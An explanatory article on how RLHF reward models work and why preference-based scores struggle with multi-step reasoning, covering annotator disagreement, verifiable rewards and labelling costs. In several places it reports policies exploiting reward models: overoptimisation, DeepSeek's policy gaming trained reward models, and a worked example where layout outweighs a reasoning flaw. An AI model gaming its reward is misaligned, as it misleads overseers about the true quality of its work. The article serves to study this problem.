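# Why static human-preference reward models struggle with multi-step reasoning, and what learned alternatives change

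## Preference reward models and their alternatives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that rates each attempt, but nobody can write a formula for that number for most of what people ask a chatbot to do. RLHF instead uses a second trained model, the *reward model*, to produce the number. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score higher. Researchers call the language model under training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for producing answers to prompts.

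The method works well for summaries and everyday instructions, but less well for long chains of reasoning, such as solutions to hard mathematics problems. Several features of the method contribute to this, and people often conflate them. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how developers build a reward model and what its score means.

### How RLHF works

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the four-step version from InstructGPT as the standard one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

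1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The training set for this step held about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Collecting preferences.** The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. Ouyang and colleagues showed a labeler between four and nine answers at once to save time. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that the labeler preferred.
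3. **Fitting the reward model.** The developers took a copy of the fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that predicts the next word, and trained the copy to output a single number for a prompt and answer together.
4. **Training the policy.** The policy answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, which carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), made high-scoring answers more likely.

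The last step includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model gives it. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For example, an answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model has its reward reduced by 2.3β.

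Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that the reward model's scores are unreliable for answers far from its training data. Ouyang and colleagues add the penalty explicitly to counter *overoptimisation*, which is training the policy so far against a reward model that the score rises while true quality falls.

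### What the score means

Labelers supply choices, while the reward model outputs numbers. An assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, through an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

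Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0 and exp(−1.0) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that roughly 73 judgments in 100 would favour A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

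Training adjusts the scores so that the labelers' actual choices become as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the labeler in the example chose A, as the model predicted, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the two scores by a larger amount, in B's favor.

Adding 100 to every score gives A 101.2 and B 100.2. The difference is still 1.0, so the probability and the loss don't change. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same point for any constant. The preference data therefore don't determine the zero point, and developers have to choose one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The added constant could even differ from one prompt to the next without affecting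 the loss, because both answers in a pair share a prompt.

A preference reward model's score ranks an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. A score of 1.2 is therefore not a probability of being correct, and rescaling does not make it one. Two wrong solutions to an equation can form a valid preference pair, and the one labelers preferred will get the higher score.

### "Static" and "learned"

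A static reward model is one that is not updated after its initial training. *Cooper* (2025), which proposes training the policy and the reward model together, uses "static" for a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* similarly treats the signal as dynamic when developers keep collecting preferences, or retrain the reward model as the policy's answers change. Writers sometimes contrast "static" preference reward models with "learned" rewards, but this wording is loose because a preference reward model is itself a neural network that learned its scores from data.

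RLHF originally updated its reward model throughout training. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare video clips, one or two seconds long, of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. While the policy kept acting, people compared its newest clips, and the reward model was continually refitted to their choices. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour. When the researchers instead collected every comparison at the beginning, the results were poor, and they concluded that feedback had to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

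In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four texts, and training already used the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, that project still gathered its labels during training, and its summarisation models mostly copied sentences from the source, which its labelers liked. The labelers also often disagreed with the researchers about quality. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected comparisons in large batches, gave labelers detailed instructions, checked their work regularly, and retrained the reward model between batches. They released 64,832 summary comparisons. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation.

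Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle of labelling and policy training indefinitely. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters, so few people had reason to object. Working in batches was a practical decision based on label quality and convenience, and it worked well for short texts.

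### Source, format and freezing

Building a reward model involves three choices, and each can go wrong in a different way. The first is the *source* of the labels, which may record what somebody liked or whether something is correct. The second is the *format* of the labels, which can compare two answers, score a single answer, or score every step. The third is whether to freeze the reward model or update it while the policy trains.

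These choices vary independently. Lambert considers a developer who pairs one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The labels now record correctness, but the data still consists of pairs, and the result is still a Bradley–Terry model whose scores have no fixed zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes other combinations. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs judged by another language model rather than people. For safety, it used answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe" on its own.

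Human labels do not have to be preferences. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct, and collected 800,000 such labels. Because human feedback can take either form, the complaint that it fails on reasoning is ambiguous. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to the four steps above, removes the separate reward model but trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so it keeps both the source and the format of the feedback.

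The main alternatives to a preference reward model differ from it in at least one of the three choices.

An **outcome reward model** predicts whether a whole solution is correct. The idea goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who called their model a verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. The verifier's output is an estimated probability of correctness, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. They used the verifier for *best-of-N* selection, which means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score.

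A **process reward model** scores each step of a solution. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), it takes the problem and the earlier steps and outputs a probability that the next step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60.

A **generative reward model** is a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its verdict or score. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the model checks the solution in words, then answers whether it is correct. The probability of the word "Yes" is the score. Lambert also applies the term to language models that compare two answers and name the better one, so a generative reward model can be based on preference or correctness.

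A **verifiable reward** comes from a check, such as answer matching, a test suite or a proof checker, rather than a trained reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, gives the policy 10 points if its answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, and keeps the KL penalty from RLHF.

| Work | Source of labels | Format | Reward model during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Human preference | Pairs of clips | Updated throughout |
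| Stiennon and colleagues | Human preference | Pairs of summaries | Fixed, with retraining between batches |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Human preference | Rankings, split into pairs | Fixed, with the option of further rounds |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Check of the final answer | Right or wrong, per solution | No reinforcement learning; best-of-N only |
| Lightman and colleagues | Human judgment of correctness | A label for each step | No reinforcement learning; best-of-N only |
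| *Tulu 3* | Automatic check | Pass or fail | Nothing to freeze |

### Why multi-step reasoning is a special case

Leaving a detail out of a summary makes it slightly worse, so a graded score suits summaries well. A solution to a mathematics problem can read as well as a good summary and still be worthless, because one uncorrected false step invalidates everything that depends on it. Longer solutions have more chances for such an error. If each step were independently right 98% of the time, a 50-step solution would be free of errors only 36% of the time.

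Zhang and colleagues give an example, from a set of school problems, of a wrong solution that a conventional reward model scored 0.999 out of 1. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He takes Netflix for $10 a month, along with Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. The solution prices the bundle at 80% of $10, or $8, adds $10 for Netflix, and subtracts the total from $60 to get a saving of $42. The arithmetic is right, and the only mistake is overlooking the word "each". The bundle actually costs 80% of $20, or $16, so Tim saves $34.

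That reward model was trained on correct and incorrect solutions, without any human preferences. Its failure suggests that preference labels are not to blame for every problem, because some errors are hard to spot wherever the labels come from.

Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both warn that some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that checking the final answer marks them as correct. *Logical validity*, meaning that each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, is therefore a different property from having the right answer, and preference labels don't necessarily track either.

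Model outputs have also become much longer. The contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds to compare two clips, and the summaries in 2020 had fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek let its reasoning model write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and later 65,536. In standard RLHF, the reward model scores each answer only once, at the end, regardless of its length.

Developers began to drop preference reward models for reasoning tasks in 2024 and 2025. *Tulu 3* gave this practice its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reported that on school mathematics, rewarding only verified correct answers worked better than adding a reward model's scores. DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6%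 to 77.9%.

DeepSeek avoided all trained reward models, including outcome and process models, on reasoning tasks because the policy learned to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have required a lot of computing and complicated the process. These objections extend beyond human-preference models and would apply even to a reward model with flawless labels if it generalised badly to new answers.

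Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning developed around control problems, where success is clearly defined, and that human preferences provide no such definition. Verifiable rewards return the method to problems with a clear definition of success, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot. For general requests, DeepSeek went back to a preference reward model when training the final DeepSeek-R1, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had found that training longer with this model could lead the policy to exploit it.

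## Annotator disagreement over reasoned answers

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, as if all labelers shared an opinion and differed only by chance. In practice, two people comparing the same answers often choose differently, partly by chance and partly because they have different tastes and overlook different errors. The label format adds to the problem because a bare choice between two answers leaves out the reason for it. These disagreements do not come from freezing the reward model, since retraining it on new votes from the same people would reproduce them.

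### How often annotators agree

Early RLHF projects reported agreement rates of about 63% to 77%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two responses. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of summary comparisons, and that researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% among a second group whose labels they did not use for training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported only about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers.

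Most of those answers were short. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied long reports, which are closer to extended reasoning. To write one, an AI system searches for evidence, reconciles it and answers an open question. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports and had three experts compare each pair. The experts came from a pool of 16 people who had at least a master's degree and had passed a trial on 20 practice pairs. The guidelines told them to read both reports in full and suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. Even so, two experts agreed only 71.4% of the time. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so the labels for the other 42.2% rest on a two-to-one vote.

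Researchers usually correct such figures for chance with a statistic called *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Cohen's kappa applies to two raters and Fleiss' kappa to larger groups. The reports appeared in random order, so chance agreement was about 50%. With observed agreement of 71.4%, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428, which matches the Fleiss' kappa that Lv and colleagues report. Researchers conventionally call this level of agreement "moderate".

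This result doesn't measure how well experts spot mistakes, because a filter had already removed reports with evident factual errors and kept the two best for each question. Lv and colleagues wanted close pairs because a model learns little from an obvious choice. Agreement varied by subject, from a kappa of 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. With chance agreement at 50%, those values correspond to raw agreement of about 67% and 75%, a modest difference.

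Lv and colleagues also treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels. Their best model matched the experts' majority on 65.68% of held-out pairs. The real ceiling is probably higher, because a majority of three experts is more reliable than a single expert. If each expert independently picked the better report 82.7% of the time, two experts would agree 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picked the better report would match the majority 92% of the time.

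Annotators also disagree about answers to ordinary chat requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets with several judgments per pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs, and they disagreed over which was better in 39% of them, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and by the same test they disagreed in 24%. Kappa, in a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

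Raters can test computer code as well as read it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that shows a user two programs written by anonymous models for the same request. The user can run both, click through the results and edit the code before voting. Zhuo and colleagues note that earlier studies found people often misjudge whether code is correct when they only read it, so letting users run the code should make their votes more reliable.

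However, running the code often doesn't settle which answer is better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that near-ties made up 41% of comparisons on BigCodeArena, against 17.6% on Chatbot Arena, the general chat platform that BigCodeArena extends. Running a program shows whether it works, but people also care about readability, efficiency and the look of the interface.

### Taste, unclear instructions and missed errors

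Some disagreement is plain taste. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem and differ in one respect, such as the number of comments. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale. For a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the version with a comment on nearly every step, while the other two preferred the version with few comments. None of them was mistaken. (The function actually crashes when the input is 0, but a vote about commenting doesn't record that.)

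Unclear instructions cause other disagreements. Sometimes the prompt has two reasonable readings. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer described the program in the first person, and the other displayed its command prompt. The labelling guidelines can also be vague. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. These annotators are judging different qualities, so averaging their votes doesn't give a better measure of any of the three.

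A rater may also miss an error. One pair of answers in HelpSteer2 concerned an algorithm for finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. A generator is a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes and does not find generators. A rater who knows the mathematics will reject that answer, but one who doesn't may find it well explained.

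To estimate how common each cause was, Zhang, Wang and colleagues labelled 50 divided pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. Their counts support this for open-ended chat, the source of most of these prompts. The counts are much weaker evidence about long solutions to hard problems, where errors are harder to find and personal taste matters less. Classifying the causes of disagreement also takes some judgment, and the researchers' own labels agreed with a kappa of only about 0.59.

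When annotators disagree about a reasoned answer, the cause of the disagreement matters more than its size. Both votes are legitimate if the annotators differ in taste, but one is wrong if an annotator has overlooked an invalid step. The training data store both cases in the same way.

### Whether a vote records a preference at all

Ghafouri and colleagues question a more basic assumption, that annotators have a preference to report. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Psychologists have since found that people also construct preferences on the spot, from whatever the wording or the order of the options brings to mind.

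The evidence from AI training data concerns values. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets and removed the annotators who gave the most inconsistent answers. This reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts on whether content was harmful, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only added random noise, removing them should have changed the averages much less.

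Judging a proof differs from judging harm because a step's validity doesn't depend on how the rater feels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that votes are probably sound when one answer is clearly better and everyone understands the question the same way. But long solutions can also make votes unreliable. A rater who stops following the argument at step 7 of 30 has no view on which solution is valid but is still asked to choose. The resulting vote may reflect the tone, the length or the final line.

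The usual check is to ask the same rater again and see whether their judgment changes. This exposes guessing, but a rater who misses the same false step both times will look reliable.

### What divided votes do to the reward

Suppose a fraction p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. If a Bradley–Terry model fits that vote exactly, the gap between the two scores is the log-odds of the vote:

r(A) − r(B) = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

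Nothing in the formula depends on the importance of what the raters were judging, so the gap measures only how widely they agreed.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for reasoning. When raters compare a sound solution with a subtly flawed one, 60% notice the flaw and choose the sound solution. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. When they compare two sound solutions, 95% prefer one for its layout, and the gap is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The policy therefore earns about seven times as much reward for improving its layout as for removing the flaw.

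If the two effects are additive, a flawed solution in the popular layout scores 2.94 − 0.41 = 2.53 higher than a sound one in the unpopular layout, and the model predicts that about 93% of raters would choose the flawed one.

The effects of the flaw and the layout need not be additive. Perhaps everyone who notices the flaw rejects the solution regardless of layout, and only the others go by layout. The sound solution would then win 62% of the votes. A reward model trained on many such mixed pairs could learn this, but one that has mostly seen flaws and layouts in separate pairs has to extrapolate, and may well add the effects. The choice of 60% matters less. If the raters who missed the flaw had chosen at random instead of preferring the flawed solution, the vote would have been 80% to 20% and the gap 1.39, still less than half the gap for layout. If a flawed solution misled most raters,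 the flaw itself would earn a positive reward.

Developers often replace the individual votes with a majority verdict, but this doesn't restore the balance between validity and layout. With three raters per pair, a 60% chance of a vote for the sound solution becomes a 64.8% chance of a majority for it, while a 95% chance of a vote for the better layout becomes 99.3%. The gap grows to 0.61 for validity and 4.92 for layout, a much larger increase for layout. Another common practice is to discard pairs that divide the raters, and the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out its most contested examples. In reasoning tasks, this could remove the very pairs in which some raters missed a subtle flaw.

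The log-odds calculation is also generous, because it assumes the model learns how divided the raters were. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry models from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and scoring 500 new pairs from each dataset. If the models had learned about disagreement, they would have given the two responses closer scores in divided pairs than in agreed ones. The test used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, with 0.5 expected from guessing. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, so their score gaps were, if anything, slightly larger on divided pairs. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority verdict made little difference.

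Automated judges also failed to reflect disagreement among annotators. A language model asked to compare the answers in MultiPref picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues did better with a different kind of reward model, trained on all the individual votes to predict an average score and a spread for each answer. Its AUROC for identifying contested pairs was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred answer about as often as the Bradley–Terry model did. It is far from reliable, and it would only flag that a pair is contested. Someone would still have to find out whether the raters differed in taste or some of them had missed an error.

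### Why votes cannot reveal the groups behind them

A developer might hope to separate the different kinds of rater by collecting more votes. With ordinary pairwise labels, no number of votes is enough. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof for the case where each rater supplies a single vote. Suppose the raters care about one feature, such as how fully a solution explains its steps. Half of them value it with weight β, and the other half dislike it with weight −β. If two solutions differ by d in that feature, the share of votes for the fuller one is

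½ σ(βd) + ½ σ(−βd) = ½

where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The two terms always sum to one half, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). Every comparison therefore splits evenly, whatever the values of β and d. Two camps with strong opposing views produce the same data as a crowd that doesn't care.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) extends the point to uneven votes. It distinguishes raters who waver, raters who hold lasting opposite views, and raters who see no difference but have to choose. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the net preference, and many mixtures of the three can produce the same one. For the flaw that received a 60% vote, the paper's formulas allow all of the following situations.

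| What lies behind the 60% vote | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with the first answer | Raters who would say "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers, choosing the sound solution six times in ten | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose the sound solution and 40% always choose the flawed one | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% see the flaw, and 80% see no difference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

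The last row is the troubling one for reasoning because a 60% vote could come from a small minority of annotators who understood the solution and a large majority who guessed, rather than from a weak majority opinion. A developer who knew this would give the minority more weight, but the reward model is trained only on the 60% and assigns the usual gap of 0.41.

Two changes to how votes are collected would help distinguish the situations in the table. Asking the same rater a question more than once reveals lasting disagreement between raters, because the rate at which different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals half of the variance between raters. Allowing "no difference" as an answer reveals when raters would otherwise be guessing. Saravanan and colleagues prove that both changes are necessary to tell all the situations apart.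 Lv and colleagues ruled out ties after finding in pilot studies that ties made borderline pairs the noisiest part of their data. That may have been sensible for their purposes, but it means we can't tell from the votes whether any raters were indifferent.

Other changes to the format would also help. Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking each rater to pick the best of three answers, rather than two, makes it possible to recover the mix of preferences under certain conditions, including that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concerns how widely raters differ on how much better one answer is than another. Most standard fitting methods cannot estimate this variation from anonymous votes, but two votes from the same person on different pairs are enough.

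These results are mathematical, and the method would be hard to apply in practice. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary votes per question and up to 64 additional repeats. Real datasets have three to five votes per pair, and every repeat raises the labelling cost. Saravanan and colleagues also acknowledge that lasting disagreement does not necessarily reflect a difference in values. Some raters will consistently prefer short proofs, and others will consistently miss a division by zero.

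### When disagreement is error

Supporters of human labelling can reasonably answer much of this criticism by noting that questions of correctness have answers, so raters who disagree can check. They may be able to settle the matter with a reference solution, a test run, or a discussion in which one rater shows the other the false step, though none of these would settle a dispute over commenting style.

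*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test set for models that judge answers about images, offers the best evidence that raters can improve. Three experts marked each long answer as correct or incorrect. In pilot rounds, all three agreed on only 61% of answers. Some raters were flagging trivial or unanswerable points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions, and explained what counted, including gaps in the logic of a mathematical solution. Unanimous agreement rose to 75%, which is equivalent to a rise in pairwise agreement from 74% to about 83%. When the raters compared two answers, the rate of what Yasunaga and colleagues call non-disagreement also rose, from 63% to 75%.

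Much of the initial disagreement therefore came from the instructions, and the developers could fix it without changing the reward model. Part of the gain in agreement may have come from narrowing the question, since raters who ignore minor issues have less to disagree about. For training a reasoning model, ignoring these issues is acceptable only if they are minor, and a small slip in a proof may not be minor.

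Reference answers also have limits, because they don't cover the reasoning steps, which people still have to read. Yasunaga and colleagues gave experts mathematical solutions that had already reached the right answer, and discarded 40% of the samples because the experts found flaws in the reasoning. Even under the improved instructions, the experts were not unanimous on a quarter of the correctness judgments.

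The reply therefore supports asking people whether a step is valid more than it supports collecting preference labels. Two raters who disagree about a step's validity have something to resolve, but two who prefer different answers may both be right, and a developer who collects only their choices can't tell afterwards whether they were.

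## The cost of human labels for long solutions

Checking every step of a long solution takes people much longer than choosing the better of two summaries. The labels are expensive because people produce them, whether they are judging correctness or stating preferences. The label format affects how many judgments a developer has to buy, and a developer who updates the reward model with new human labels, instead of freezing it, has to buy them repeatedly.

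### How the cost grows

A labeler has to read a solution before judging it, and for a hard problem also needs enough training to follow the argument. Developers often pay several people to judge the same solution because individuals make mistakes. They may also have to pay for new labels after the policy changes, because it no longer produces the kind of solution that people labeled before.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a training set of N problems with n sampled solutions to each. Labelling each solution as a whole takes Nn labels. If the average solution has m steps, labelling every step takes Nnm labels. When each problem has a known final answer, a program can label every solution by comparing its answer with the known one, so the developer needs only N reference answers.

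Grading ten solutions to each of 10,000 problems, with 20 steps per solution, would take 10,000 reference answers, 100,000 whole-solution labels or 2 million step labels. Sampling ten times as many solutions would multiply the number of whole-solution or step labels by ten but require no more reference answers.

Counting labels exaggerates how much more work it takes to judge steps than whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues point out that when the answer can't be easily checked, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. A careful labeler has to read every step anyway. Preference labels take even more work, because the labeler has to check two solutions to produce one label. Whole-solution labels and preferences save human time only if labelers skip some of the checking.

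Making labels accurate adds to the cost. Suppose a rater judges each step correctly 98% of the time. The chance of judging all 20 steps of a solution correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of the solutions would have at least one wrong label. If three raters vote on each step, the majority is right with probability 0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02, or about 99.9%. The chance of getting all 20 steps right rises to about 98%, but labeling costs three times as much.

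This calculation assumes that errors are independent, both between raters and between steps. Real errors probably cluster on the difficult steps. Suppose every rater judges 19 of the steps correctly and has a two-in-three chance of judging the remaining one correctly. A single rater still gets the whole solution right about 67% of the time, but a majority vote of three raises that to only 74%. If most raters misjudge the hard step, voting makes the labels worse.

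Labels can also go out of date. According to Lambert, preference data work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, and Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Labeling K batches of equal size costs K times as much as labeling one. Reference answers stay usable longer because a program can compare them with the newest model's answers.

### Two labelling projects

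PRM800K, a 2023 dataset from Lightman and colleagues, is an early example of large-scale step labelling. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then kept mixing in more test questions to catch anyone whose work got worse.

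The project collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers removed the quality-control labels and those from tasks that labelers couldn't complete, roughly a quarter of the total. This left a training set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Lightman and colleagues also found ways to reduce the labelling work. At first they asked labelers to judge several alternatives for each step, and people spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. For the other 95% of the data, labelers judged ready-made solutions and stopped at the first wrong step. They were mainly given solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored highly with the current reward model, which was retrained between ten rounds of labelling. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated that selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting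 them at random. That experiment used their largest reward model in place of human labelers, because human feedback was too expensive.

All the solutions in PRM800K came from one fixed model that the researchers did not train further with reinforcement learning, so they never had to replace labels to keep up with a changing model.

Solutions to harder problems take far more time to grade. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test set from 80 recent problems in competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three leading models of the time wrote the solutions, and 52 annotators graded them, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator graded each solution, and three rounds of review followed. The set has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total and took more than 500 hours of work.

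Labeling took about 2.5 hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step. This agrees with Pandit and colleagues' averages of 90 minutes to grade each solution and 63 minutes to review it. The longest took up to four hours, even though annotators had the official solutions and could use mathematical software and language models.

The grading rules partly explain how long annotation took. Annotators had to confirm that the conditions of each theorem a solution invoked were met, and if it dismissed a case with "by a similar argument", they had to check that the argument carried over. Reading time therefore depends partly on what a solution leaves out, so a short proof can take longer to check than a long one.

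Labelling as many solutions as PRM800K contains, at 2.5 hours each, would take about 190,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work for one person. Training data need less review than a test set, but even with no review, grading at 90 minutes per solution would take more than 110,000 hours.

### What labels cost

Published prices mostly concern ordinary preference pairs. A common estimate of $0.67 per human label comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee and colleagues, 2023), which compares human feedback with feedback from language models. They multiplied Google Cloud's price for human annotation, about $0.11 per 50 words, by 304 words, the average combined length of a Reddit post and two summaries of it. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts. At the same rate, comparing two 5,000-word solutions would cost about $22.

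For the same task, Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label cost $0.06, which covered asking the model twice with the summaries in opposite orders. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that a Chinese project paid three people a total of ¥6.3, a little under $1, to label a pair. Labelling a prompt's nine answers, which make 36 pairs, cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5. A more elaborate procedure, which labelled mathematics and multiple-choice questions more accurately, cost ¥0.35. Lambert gives the most recent figures.

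| Source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | $0.67 per pair | $0.06 per pair |
| *HRLAIF*, 2024 | ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators | ¥0.32 per prompt, with nine answers |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt | Under $0.01 |

The price of a label is only part of the expense. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Developers have to book labelers for mathematics and coding weeks in advance. They often discard much of the early data because of quality problems, and data they can't use promptly may go stale.

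Cheap AI labels can work well for short texts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with summaries, reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences with 74.2% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. But people preferred summaries from the two resulting policies equally often.

### Combining human and AI labels

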